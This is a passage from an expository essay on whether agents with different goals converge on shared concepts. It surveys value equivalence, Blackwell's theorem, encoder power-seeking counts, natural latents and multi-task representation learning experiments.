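Their experiments show why such a model might suit a small agent. They limited the models' capacity and compared value-equivalent models with conventional ones, which are trained to predict every transition as accurately as possible. In two small environments, "four rooms" and "catch", the value-equivalent models led to better policies at every capacity, with the largest advantage at the lowest capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, adds that conventional methods ignore what the model is for and so may model irrelevant aspects of the environment.

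Agents that each serve many varied goals have to approach the same true model, but small agents with one goal each do better with different wrong models. Neither result covers agents that have different goals and equally little memory.

### A lookout with a few flags

In *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, the pseudonymous writer paulom looks for the simplest setting in which to ask when different goals call for the same information. A lookout in a tower sees the whole bay (the *context*) and raises one of a few flags (the *signal*). A captain who can see only the flag then chooses an action, and the utility depends on the context and the action. The lookout and captain represent parts of one agent, and the flag represents the internal state through which the agent's perceptions can affect its actions.

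The rule for choosing flags is called an encoder. Its value to an agent is the expected utility the agent gets if the captain makes the best possible use of the flags. paulom asks when agents with different utility functions prefer the same encoder.

An encoder that doesn't use chance just sorts contexts into groups, since it doesn't matter which flag stands for which group. Chance never helps, because every encoder that uses it can be replaced by one that doesn't, needs no more flags and does at least as well. The question is interesting only when there are fewer flags than contexts and fewer flags than actions. With as many flags as contexts, the lookout can identify the context exactly, and with as many flags as actions, she can tell the captain what to do.

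When flags are scarce, every grouping of contexts is the best one for some goal. We can construct such a goal by giving the captain one action for each group and letting her succeed only if her action matches the group the context belongs to.

### What every goal agrees on

Some signals are better than others whatever the goal. Suppose one lookout always identifies a ship's nationality correctly, and another gets it wrong one time in five, at random. A captain who employs the first lookout could imitate the second by randomly changing one report in five. She can therefore achieve anything with the first lookout that she could with the second, so she has no reason to prefer the second, whatever her goal.

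Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as good as another for all utility functions if and only if someone could produce the second from the first without looking at the context again, by merging flags or scrambling them at random. The second signal is then called a *garbling* of the first.

The example of the two lookouts proves one direction. The proof of the other starts with all the ways a captain's actions can depend on the context when she sees a given signal. These form a convex set, because she can mix any two policies by tossing a coin. If the second signal isn't a garbling of the first, it allows some pattern of action outside the first signal's set. A flat boundary can separate that pattern from the set, and the direction of the boundary defines a utility function that ranks the pattern above everything in the set. A captain with that utility function would therefore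 prefer the second signal.

All goals agree that adding information to a report makes it better, but they agree on no other ranking of reports. The amount of information alone doesn't determine which report is more useful. A lookout who reports the position of every fishing boat supplies far more information than one who reports only whether a warship is coming, but a captain who fears warships wants the second report. If two different encoders sort the possible states of the bay into the same number of groups, neither is better than the other for every goal.

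Restricting what the goals can be about helps a little. The caretaker who read a barometer in the evening cared only about rain, so she could merge readings that implied the same chance of it, and anyone else whose goals depended only on rain could use her notes. But suppose the chance of rain can be 10%, 50% or 90%, and her memory has room for only two different notes. If covering the hay costs 30 and rain on uncovered hay costs 100, she should separate 10% from the rest. If covering costs 70, she should separate 90% instead. paulom shows that, typically, goals about the same system call for the same information when an agent has room for every relevant difference, but no single grouping suits them all when it has less room.

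### A shared world of outcomes

Agents with different goals can agree more strongly on what information they need if different actions in different contexts can lead to the same outcomes and the agents care only about outcomes. Two people who want to reach different towns may then both need to know where the station is. The post's main example has this structure, which a dispensing machine can illustrate.

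The machine holds ten items. A noticeboard at the other end of the building shows one of four colours and one of five shapes each morning, with all 20 combinations equally likely. To get any item, an agent selects it and then sets either the colour dial or the shape dial to match the board. The right shape setting always works, but the right colour setting fails 1% of the time. A wrong setting produces nothing.

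The agent has to remember what it saw on the board until it reaches the machine. If its memory has only four possible states, it can store the colour and succeed 99% of the time. If it stored the shape instead, it would succeed at most 80% of the time, because it would have to confuse two of the five shapes. With five states, it can store the shape exactly.

| Memory states | Success if the agent stores the colour | Success if it stores the shape |
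|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

With four states, encoding the colour is best for every goal that needs an item, whichever item that is. With five, encoding the shape is best for all of these goals. This is much stronger than anything Blackwell's theorem gives, since one encoder is better for all these goals than every other encoder of the same size.

The colour gives no information about the shape, so an agent with four memory states and an agent with five can want the same item, act as well as their memories allow, and know nothing in common about the board. According to paulom, similar examples can make the best information to store change completely at as many memory sizes as we like. More capable agents don't necessarily start with a less capable agent's concepts and add detail.

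In this example the switch gains only one percentage point, so an agent with five states that tolerated a 1% failure rate could keep storing the colour. But if the colour dial worked 81% of the time, an agent with four states would still do better storing the colour, and moving to five states would raise its success rate by 19 points.

An increase in an agent's capacity can also be worth more than the previous increase. In another of the post's examples, matching a two-valued feature earns 8, matching a three-valued feature earns 21, doing nothing earns 0 and a mistake loses 1,000. An agent earns 0 with one signal, 8 with two and 21 with three. The third signal adds 13, more than the 8 the second adds, because it lets the agent switch to matching the three-valued feature.

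### When agreement survives more capacity

In a more encouraging variation on the machine, the board shows a colour and names one of the ten items as the day's special. The colour dial works as before. The machine also has a second procedure that never fails but dispenses only the special. To use it, the agent has to know both the colour and that its item is the special.

With four memory states, storing the colour is again best for every goal. With five, the best use of the extra state depends on the goal. An agent that wants item 3 might use it for red mornings when item 3 is the special, while an agent that wants item 7 might use it for red mornings when item 7 is. Both agents still divide mornings by colour and only add a further distinction. The extra state helps very little, because even perfect use of the second procedure would raise the success rate from 99% to 99.1%.

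If memory is scarce, both agents would stop at four states and store the same thing. paulom thinks practically useful natural abstractions would need this kind of behaviour, in which agents agree on a model far smaller than complete knowledge and then make small refinements that depend on their goals. The post acknowledges that these worlds were designed to produce the result, and it leaves open which realistic conditions make a world more like this machine than the previous one.

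Capacity may also matter less than the machines suggest. Wentworth points out that people can recognise trees and reason about what tree DNA has in common without holding the sequence in their heads. An agent can refer to a summary that is too large for it to store, much as a person can write "look at the board" on her hand. paulom finds this intuitively compelling but isn't sure it solves the whole problem. A concept might be so large that an agent couldn't store even a reference to it, or its implications might be too complicated to use. Nobody in this discussion has a formal model of how such references work.

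### Power-seeking in the choice of what to notice

So far, agreement has meant agreement among all goals, a much higher standard than the instrumental convergence thesis requires. To find what *most* goals favour, paulom adapts the counting method of the power-seeking theorems, which shuffles utilities among outcomes.

Suppose the robot's two doors now have locks, and a notice in the lobby gives a new code for each every morning. The codes are too long to guess, and the robot can remember only one. The code for the right door keeps three of the four rooms available, so it is the better one to remember in 18 of the 24 rankings. The robot's first choice is now which information to remember, and the count is the same as when it was choosing a door.

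The general proof treats the problem as a two-step decision. The agent first chooses an encoder, which brings no reward in itself, and then chooses a policy, which produces an outcome. Each encoder therefore counts as a position with a certain amount of power. Suppose the outcomes available with one encoder contain n separate copies, under reshuffling, of those available with another. Then, for any distribution of goals that treats the outcomes symmetrically, the probability that the first encoder is optimal and the second isn't is at least n times the probability that the second is optimal and the first isn't.

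In this model, weak natural abstraction "is equivalent to power seeking tendencies in the agent's choice of abstraction". This is the most direct connection in the literature between shared means and shared information. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want has reason to notice whatever keeps the most outcomes achievable, and so do agents that want different things.

However, the proof establishes only the weak principle that most agents usually prefer some abstractions to others, which paulom calls obviously true. It doesn't show that most agents settle on a small number of abstractions, which an alignment researcher would want to know. The theorem also allows many cases in which both encoders are optimal, so a factor of n doesn't mean that agents choose the first encoder n times as often as the second.

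Majority preferences can form a cycle. More goals may favour encoder 1 over encoder 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, as sometimes happens with voters and candidates. The post avoids this by comparing how often each encoder is best, or how good it is on average. The number of goals that favour an encoder also depends on the list of outcomes, as it did for the doors.

The model leaves out most of the real world's structure. Contexts, signals and actions are plain lists with no parts, no distances between them and no extended sequence of events. Wentworth's account of abstraction needs distance, because it concerns information that is relevant far away. paulom suggests that adding distance is the obvious next step: if most things that agents could care about are far from any given place, most agents will care mainly about the information that reaches distant places. The model also ignores how much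 computation agents need, assumes that they choose the best policy, and barely addresses encoders that are similar but not identical.

### Two robots with the same questions

Nayebi assumes that two agents already perform well on the same bets about future observations, and asks what they must both remember rather than which information they would choose.

Suppose four corridors look alike, so a robot can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. In its tests, the robot must predict whether the next door leads to the kitchen and whether the lift will arrive within a minute.

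| Corridor | Next door leads to the kitchen | Lift arrives within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 90% |
| D | 10% | 10% |

Nayebi sets a margin γ and sorts the answers into clear bets for, clear bets against, and cases too close to call. With a margin of 0.3, a chance of at least 80% is a clear bet for, and a chance of at most 20% is a clear bet against. Each history's profile lists its answers to all the tests. Corridor B's profile is "for, against".

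A robot whose regret approaches zero must keep corridors with opposite clear answers apart in its memory. If any two histories with different profiles have opposite clear answers on at least one test, the robot's memory determines the profile. If the robot also stores no distinctions beyond the profile, an assumption called minimality, then the profile determines the memory too. When both conditions hold for two robots, each robot's memory is the profile under different labels, so relabeling one memory gives the other.

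This result depends heavily on minimality. A robot that also remembered the colour of the carpets would bet just as well, so the regret bound does not rule out the extra memory. Without minimality, both memories must contain the tested distinctions, but either can contain anything else. Real systems often have spare capacity, so the overlap between two of them could be a small part of what each one stores.

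The requirement that regret vanish also matters, because it excludes agents like the one with four memory states at the dispensing machine, which did as well as it could and still failed 1% of the time. The corollary therefore doesn't cover how two agents that are too small for their tasks would use their limited memory.

The bets also require an agent to answer a particular question, while ordinary goals often let it choose. If both dials on the first machine worked every time, one agent could store only the colour and another only the shape. Both would achieve the same goal in the same world with no regret, yet they would share no information about the board. Competent agents must store the same fact only when they cannot succeed without it.

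### When the questions differ

A robot that answers only questions about the kitchen needs a memory that separates corridors A and B from C and D. A robot that answers only questions about the lift needs to separate A and C from B and D. Each can be perfect at its own job and unable to help with the other's. A third robot that answers both kinds of question must distinguish all four corridors. We could work out either specialist's memory from the third robot's, but not the reverse, so the third robot's information is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

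How often each question comes up can also matter. Two robots with zero regret and the same list of questions need the same distinctions, whatever the frequencies. But suppose only 1% of one robot's tests concern the lift. If it bets on the lift without remembering anything relevant, its regret on those tests is about 0.44, which adds only 0.0044 to its overall average. A robot with low but nonzero average regret could therefore lack any information about the lift. Nayebi proves a bound for tests that come in separate blocks, and the bound weakens in the same way as a block becomes rarer.

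Instrumental convergence can give agents with different goals some of the same questions to answer. The farmer and the miner both had to bet on which road out of town was open, so both have reason to remember the state of the roads, but the miner still has no reason to remember the soil. Such agreement can be as fragile as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests. If the town builds a road that never floods, neither woman needs to remember which of the old roads was open.

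## Can two accurate world-models use different concepts?

Agents that keep the same information can use different concepts to represent it. Two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this problem, known as indeterminacy.

Suppose a bay has two harbours, each with one ferry that can leave in the morning. Both sail on 41% of mornings, neither sails on 41%, and each sails alone on 9%. Three villagers, who can't see the open sea, explain this pattern differently.

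| Villager | What explains the pattern | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The weather at sea, which is calm on half of all mornings | Each captain sails if it is calm and stays in port if it is rough, but independently does the opposite 10% of the time |
| Postman | The east captain, who sails on half of all mornings | The west captain makes the same choice 82% of the time |
| Innkeeper | The west captain, who sails on half of all mornings | The east captain makes the same choice 82% of the time |

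All three models give exactly the right percentages, so watching more mornings won't show which is correct. Holding one ferry in port might, but that would be a new kind of observation.

In the teacher's model, the weather is a *latent variable*, a quantity used to explain observations but not observed directly. She can't define "calm" in the postman's terms, because the east captain's choice matches the weather only 90% of the time. Both models are accurate, but neither contains the other's main concept.

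### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its latent variable translates into another agent's terms, whatever those terms are. They divide the observations into parts, such as X₁ for the east harbour and X₂ for the west. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). If the teacher knew the weather, news from the east harbour would tell her nothing more about the west.
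- **Redundancy:** each part is enough on its own to recover the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The weather satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because one ferry is a poor guide to it. Now suppose each harbour has nine ferries, and each captain independently follows the weather 90% of the time. The majority's choice at either harbour then matches the weather on all but about one morning in 1,100, so the weather is very nearly natural.

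The theorem concerns two agents, here the teacher and the postman, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. The teacher can be certain that her latent is a function of the postman's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. When her latent is a function of his, anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose the postman's latent had a value compatible with both calm and rough weather. Given that value, the harbours would be independent, so the east fleet could sometimes indicate calm while the west fleet indicated rough. Redundancy rules this out, so his latent must determine the weather.

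We can also prove that no weaker condition is enough. The postman could use the complete list of east ferries that sail as his latent, because once he knows it, learning it again can't improve his predictions about the west. The teacher's latent can then be a function of his only if she can recover it from the east fleet alone. The innkeeper could likewise use the list of west ferries, so the teacher must also be able to recover her latent from the west fleet alone, and these two requirements together are called redundancy.

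### How much error the theorem tolerates

Real latents hardly ever meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits of entropy. A fair coin toss has one bit before anyone looks at it and none afterwards. If H(Λ_T | Λ_P) is the uncertainty that the postman's latent leaves about the teacher's, then

H(Λ_T | Λ_P) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is how far the postman's latent falls short of making the harbours independent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about the teacher's latent that remains after seeing one harbour. If ε_med is zero, the limit depends only on the size of the fleets.

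| Ferries at each harbour | Uncertainty about the weather after seeing one harbour | Limit on what the postman's latent leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits | 0.01 bits |

The weather has only one bit of entropy, so the guarantee is almost useless with one ferry and very strong with nine.

If both agents' latents are natural, each agent's latents determine the other's. The two sets then carry the same information under different labels, as the memories of Nayebi's two robots do.

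### What the agents must already share

A reader commenting on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) pointed out that an AI can learn from data that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem still applies wherever two agents make the same predictions about some part of the world, even if they learned from different sources and disagree about the rest.

Within that part, however, the theorem requires both agents to divide the observations in the same way, and each latent to explain the entire connection between the resulting parts. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but as stated it assumes that the agents' predictions match exactly. A rule in the paper's appendix suggests that small disagreements would add only small errors.

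The earlier proofs about competent agents don't establish all of this. Richens and colleagues' error bound allows even agents with many goals to disagree about whether a rare event is possible, and agents with few goals to differ much more. The fisher whose model contained no crabs would predict different things about the bay's crabs than someone who catches them, so the theorem wouldn't apply to their views on that subject.

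### A biased coin

Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and divides the results into two batches of 1,000. Given the bias p, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch alone also gives an estimate of p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), or about 0.016 if p is near 0.5. The bias therefore nearly satisfies both conditions.

How well one batch of flips determines the coin's bias depends on how precisely we want to know it, because no finite number of flips fixes every decimal place. Suppose all biases were equally likely beforehand. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the bias has about 3.4 bits of entropy, of which about 0.3 remain after we see one batch. Rounded to the nearest hundredth, it has about 6.7 bits, of which about 2.3 remain. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover, but the rounded bias mediates less well between the batches, because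 two coins that both round to 0.6 can still have different exact biases, which affect both batches.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a simpler case, where the quantity to recover is the median of a batch, which shows whether most flips were heads. The two batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, so by the theorem the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. An earlier version of their work allowed latents that the data did not fully determine, which led to weaker guarantees. In a post also called *Natural Latents*, they report a proof that whenever this looser kind of natural latent exists, a fully determined one exists too.

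How redundant the bias is also depends on how the flips are grouped. It is nearly redundant over two large batches but far from redundant over 2,000 separate flips, because a single flip reveals very little about it.

Researchers can also use the theorem to learn about a model they don't understand. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, one agent explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while another predicts them equally well with a complicated neural network. If the first 100 numbers are independent of the next 100 given some activity in the network, that activity must approximately encode the die's bias, though it may encode a great deal else as well.

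### A box of gas

The latents discussed so far have come from an agent's model of the world. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth uses a box of gas to argue that some summaries are good because of how the physical world works, regardless of who is observing it.

The molecules in the box keep colliding, and every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Suppose each collision makes an error ten times larger. An error of one part in 10¹⁵ would then be as large as the quantity itself after about 15 collisions. An observer with instruments a million times more precise could follow the molecules for only six more collisions. Any real observer, even a superintelligence, therefore soon loses track of everything that helps predict the gas except what the collisions leave unchanged: the gas's total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

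In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent over separate regions. Each region is large enough to give nearly the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about those of another. Wentworth calls this kind of argument "territory-first" because it refers mostly to the gas and hardly at all to any particular mind.

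This is a good argument that natural latents exist outside toy examples. Inferring shared concepts from it also requires showing that natural latents are common and that agents with different goals will use them. The translation theorem doesn't prove either claim.

### How common are natural latents?

Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent must always give the same result when calculated from either part of the observations, and the parts must be independent once it is known. With one ferry at each harbour, no quantity comes close to meeting both conditions.

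Wentworth and Lorell point to language as evidence that agreement on concepts is widespread. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. This is good evidence that people share many concepts before they share words for them, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because people also have similar brains.

Whether a natural latent exists can depend on how someone divides up the world. Suppose two beads slide along a wire but always stay on the same side of its middle. Either bead's position shows which side the pair is on, so that information is redundant. But someone could describe the beads equally well by their midpoint and the distance between them. If the beads behave alike on both sides, the distance gives no information about the side, so the redundancy is gone. This objection appears in a long 2023 review of Wentworth's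 theory, along with the observation that physicists use both kinds of description.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because things mainly affect what is near them. A variable that mixed five distant patches of space would be an odd choice for an agent that senses each patch separately. The reviewers weren't convinced, because a centre of mass also combines separate objects and is reasonable to track. This locality rules out many strange descriptions, but it guarantees shared latents only if the remaining descriptions all agree about what is redundant, which nobody has proved.

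The review also objected that Wentworth's earlier theorems described what survives over infinite distances, while most useful summaries work over finite ones. For example, how fast a gear turns matters to someone across the room but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, since it applies to two finite sets of observations and quantifies the error. The review also complained that no theorem shows that good summaries are small, and this is still true. Wentworth accepted that he had overstated what his results proved about the size of summaries.

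### Objections from physics

Some critics think an observer's choices affect even the summary of a gas, which is supposed to be the clearest case of a summary determined by the world. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that fit what they have measured. Since positions and speeds vary continuously, they have to divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells. This is called coarse-graining, and nothing in classical physics fixes the size of the cells.

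But for a given number of molecules, changing the size of the cells adds the same amount to the entropy of every state and doesn't affect the energy, the volume or the number of molecules. The objection is stronger if it concerns which quantities an observer measures. Chaos limits that choice, because it soon makes most alternatives useless for prediction. Over a short enough time, however, an observer with very precise instruments could still use details that another observer had to ignore.

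A related objection is that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since molecules and light can both have a temperature despite being made of very different things. Temperature can still be a natural latent within each system, because redundancy and mediation concern particular observations. But explaining why an agent would put the two temperatures under one concept requires a further argument.

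Critics also doubt that physical theories fit together into one description of the world. Ray optics treats light as travelling in straight lines, and it wrongly predicts infinite brightness where many rays meet. Wave optics instead predicts fine fringes there. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that understanding these fringes takes ideas from both theories, since waves explain why they form and rays explain their overall shape. If so, agents that studied the world at different scales might develop concepts that no single theory unites.

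Wentworth and Lorell claim that if an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, the old theory's natural latents for those parts will carry over. This translation theorem doesn't require one theory to reduce smoothly to the other. A concept from ray optics can meet the theorem's conditions where light is not focused and both theories predict the same brightness. Where rays meet, the predictions differ and the theorem guarantees nothing. The objection therefore limits where a concept can be shared, but it doesn't show that concepts can't be shared where the theories agree.

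The objection about observation is harder to answer. Every measurement is a physical interaction, so a thermometer takes a little heat from the bath it measures. Each instrument also works at a particular scale, and its designers chose what it should detect. Two agents with different senses may have no observations in common, and the theorem would then have no shared X₁ and X₂ to apply to.

In a published conversation, Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect. But observers can extend their senses. People have built cameras that detect infrared light, which the eye can't see, and they now reason about infrared images almost as easily as ordinary ones. An agent that gains from more information has an instrumental reason to build such devices, which should increase the overlap between its observations and those of other agents, though it is unknown by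 how much.

### Same information, different concepts

Even if two agents have the same natural latent, they may not be able to recognise it in each other. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but finding 89 and 97 is much harder than multiplying them, and factoring a number hundreds of digits long can be practically impossible. The 2023 review uses a similar example from cryptography to show that one agent's latent could be a function of another's that nobody can compute in practice. Wentworth agreed that his theorems didn't cover how agents encode their abstractions. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still lists this among the main open problems, along with how to find the laws that connect high-level quantities.

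Two agents may also split up the same information differently. One engineer might record a gear's speed and temperature, while another records the product and ratio of the two. Each could calculate the other's numbers, so if the first pair is a natural latent, the second is too. Most people would still say speed and temperature are the better concepts.

Wentworth's partial solution is to look at the gear's surroundings as well. Comparing the gear with the oil around it picks out temperature, because the two have the same temperature, and comparing it with the belt it drives picks out speed for the same reason. The product of temperature and speed doesn't match across either pair. This gives agents a reason to separate the two quantities, provided they have to deal with the oil and the belt as well as the gear.

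*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts such as "car", "tree" and "rolling" probably involve several latents, each natural over different observations. It proposes building these more complicated structures out of natural latents and then proving similar guarantees for them. The existing theorem is therefore only a starting point for explaining why two minds might both have the concept of a tree.

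### Would agents with different goals use them?

The theorem assumes that each agent has a latent that fully explains how the parts are connected, but an agent needs such a latent only if its goal depends on that connection. A passenger who can see her own ferry doesn't need to predict the other harbour, so she could do without the concept of weather, much as one of Nayebi's robots could ignore the lift.

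Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect many agents to use natural latents anyway. First, a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the whole connection between the parts. If someone at the east harbour is helping a colleague predict the west fleet, reporting on each of the nine ferries takes nine bits, while sending "calm" or "rough" takes one and works almost as well. Second, a natural latent contains everything that can be recovered from each part separately, so an agent that may lose its view of either harbour has reason to track the weather.

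Both arguments are plausible and depend on what the agent has to do. The first requires an agent that must predict one part of a system from another with limited memory or communication. The second requires an agent that can't rely on any single source. Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitions and say that convergence between minds was not the paper's main focus.

An agent might care only about where one particular molecule in a gas will be an hour from now. Wentworth argues that such an agent would have no better summary of the gas than its pressure, volume and temperature, because chaos makes any more detailed forecast impossible. But knowing the pressure doesn't help predict where in the box that molecule will be. The agent's unusual goal therefore doesn't lead it to a useful rival concept, but the agent also has no reason to adopt ours.

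Wentworth answers this kind of case by appealing to instrumental convergence. He compares some agents to someone playing a board game who learns only late what counts as winning. Until then, it helps to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. An agent in that position also has reason to learn many natural abstractions, and to be able to pick up new ones when it needs them. He thinks people have this ability and expects dangerous or very useful AI systems to have it too. On this view, if an AI developed a goal about patterns of molecules, people could still learn its concepts once they focused on them.

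This is a reasonable argument about what general-purpose agents could learn, but it doesn't show that they would use the same concepts from day to day. A botanist can learn a sailor's names for the parts of a ship and then go back to thinking about plants. Some concepts may also depend on how a mind is built. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggested that love, humour and probably consciousness come naturally to people but may not to an AI. An AI could perhaps predict when people will laugh without sorting things into funny and unfunny for its own purposes.

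## Do learners with more goals form more accurate and more similar representations?

Every goal rules out some ways of representing the world. The cook and the dyer in the wood had four kinds of mushroom, since each was yellow or purple and edible or poisonous. There are 15 ways to sort four kinds into groups. The cook can use any of the 4 that never mix edible kinds with poisonous ones, and the dyer can use any of the 4 that never mix yellow with purple. Someone who both cooks and dyes can use only the one that keeps all four kinds apart.

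This example illustrates the principle that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few. As with value equivalence, an extra task never enlarges the set of adequate representations, and it shrinks the set only if it depends on something the other tasks don't. The principle doesn't determine which of these representations a learner will find, so answering that requires experiments.

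### When the reward moves

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) starts with a three-by-three grid. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward by entering the right-hand column. Moving right is best everywhere, so the agent can treat all nine squares as a single state. Lehnert and colleagues call this representation *reward-maximising* because it keeps just enough information to act well.

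*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) defines a stricter kind of representation, called *reward-predictive*, which must allow accurate predictions of the rewards that would follow any sequence of actions, including foolish ones. In the grid, that requires knowing the column but not the row, so three states are enough.

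In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) then move the reward to the middle column. An agent that knows its column only has to learn to step left from the right-hand side. An agent with a single state can't tell which side it is on. If it moves left or right at random, it needs two moves on average to reach the middle from either side, even though one is enough.

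| What the agent can tell apart | Right-hand column pays | Middle column pays | Middle row pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one state) | Acts optimally | Has to guess | Has to guess |
| Columns (three states) | Acts optimally | Acts optimally | Has to guess |
| Squares (nine states) | Acts optimally | Acts optimally | Acts optimally |

To check that the advantage wasn't specific to this example, Lehnert and colleagues tried all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states. They scored each grouping on one task by the reward it earned and by how well it predicted rewards, then tested the top 5% on each score in other tasks. The groupings chosen for prediction earned more in the new tasks than those chosen for reward. This held for grids with columns, for 100 random tasks that shared a hidden structure, and for mazes in which both the walls and the rewards moved. In the mazes, where an agent needs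 to know its exact position, the advantage shrank when groupings could have only three groups of states.

They also gave agents a series of 20 tasks, each built on one of two hidden groupings. An agent that selected groupings for prediction needed only those two, while an agent that selected them for reward needed at least four or five to do equally well. In some settings, the second agent memorised a new grouping for almost every task.

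These agents had only one reward at a time. Their representations transferred because they had to predict the result of every plan, which amounts to answering many questions about a single goal. So having many final goals is only one of the things that can push an agent towards a fuller representation. Agents are also only pushed to represent what affects the reward. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the columns would not help in a task arranged in rows, and their random tasks shared a structure because the researchers built it in.

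### Networks that learn several tasks

Neural networks don't choose from a list of groupings, so researchers have to work out what the networks have learned. Researchers often ask whether a representation is *disentangled*, meaning that it encodes the factors behind the data, such as an object's size and position, in separate directions. A change in size then doesn't affect the part that encodes position.

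In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) used three collections of images with known factors. For each collection, they created ten tasks, each of which was to predict a number calculated from the factors by a random formula. They trained one network on all ten tasks and ten networks on one task each. The ten-task network was usually much more disentangled. In almost every comparison, it beat even the best single-task network by more than one standard deviation.

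The single-task networks also lost information about the images. When the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the original images from each representation, it produced close copies from the ten-task representation and very poor ones from the single-task representations. The principle predicts this, since a network trained on one task can discard whatever that task doesn't require.

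However, disentanglement didn't clearly improve performance. When Maziarka and colleagues gave networks representations that other methods had already disentangled, performance improved on some collections but not others. The network's design also affected how disentangled it became. A network with a separate output stage for each of the ten tasks was more disentangled than one with a single stage for all ten.

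### Two buyers and a pear

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that learning many tasks can force an agent to form a particular kind of representation. The world has a hidden state with D coordinates. The agent receives a series of noisy readings of this state, scrambled by a fixed function that always gives different readings different outputs. It has to answer N yes-or-no questions about whether the hidden state lies on a particular side of a line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface). An optimal agent reports the correct probability of "yes" for each question.

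The proof uses the fact that these probabilities reveal distances. If μ is the best estimate of the hidden state after t readings with noise σ, the probability of a yes to question i is approximately

p_i = Φ(√t (c_i · μ − b_i) / σ)

Here c_i is a unit vector, b_i sets the line's position, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A probability of 50% means that the estimate is on the line, and 84% means that it is one typical error beyond it. The estimate's distances from D lines in independent directions determine its position.

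Suppose two buyers, a greengrocer and a jam-maker, measure a pear's ripeness and size relative to the average pear. Each takes four readings with noise of 0.2, so the mean of their readings is typically off by 0.1. The greengrocer asks whether the pear is riper than average and whether it is larger than average. The jam-maker asks whether ripeness plus size is above zero and whether ripeness is greater than size.

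| Buyer | First answer | Second answer | Estimate that both answers imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greengrocer | 84% yes | 50% yes | Ripeness 0.1, size 0 |
| Jam-maker | 76% yes | 76% yes | Ripeness 0.1, size 0 |

The buyers have no question in common, yet both must encode the same estimate of the pear. This is unusually direct support for the claim that different goals lead to the same information. It holds only if each buyer's questions together cover every direction. If the jam-maker asked only about ripeness, her answers would contain no information about size, however many questions she added.

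Noise is essential because with perfect readings, every answer would be 0% or 100%, and a pear far from the line would get the same answer as one close to it. Nayebi's bets had a similar limit, because they revealed only whether a probability was above or below one half.

According to the theorem's second part, if the network calculates its answers with a standard S-shaped output function, a simple weighted sum of its internal state gives the estimate. As the number of random questions grows far beyond D, the coordinates also come to occupy perpendicular directions. This part is weaker evidence about minds in general than the first, because it depends on how the network produces its answers, while the first applies to any optimal agent with enough varied questions.

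### What the trained networks learned

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which take in readings one at a time and update an internal state. For networks with two hidden coordinates to track, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity to predict the coordinates in three quarters of the space, then tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r², the share of the variation explained, was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the fit used all four quarters. Both figures are close to the ceiling of about 0.98, which is what a perfect average of 20 readings would reach at the noise level they tested.

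The fit improved with more tasks, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar quarters narrowed. In worlds with more coordinates, networks did badly when they had fewer tasks than coordinates and much better when they had at least as many. With at least that many, transformers, the type of network used in language models, were almost perfect, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. So the number of tasks only has to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, although the space grows much faster. Extra noise in training also helped, and could make 3 tasks as useful as 12.

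The two sets of experiments measure somewhat different things. Single units in these networks often responded to both coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues point out that measures that look for one factor per unit, like those Maziarka's team used, could miss this kind of disentanglement.

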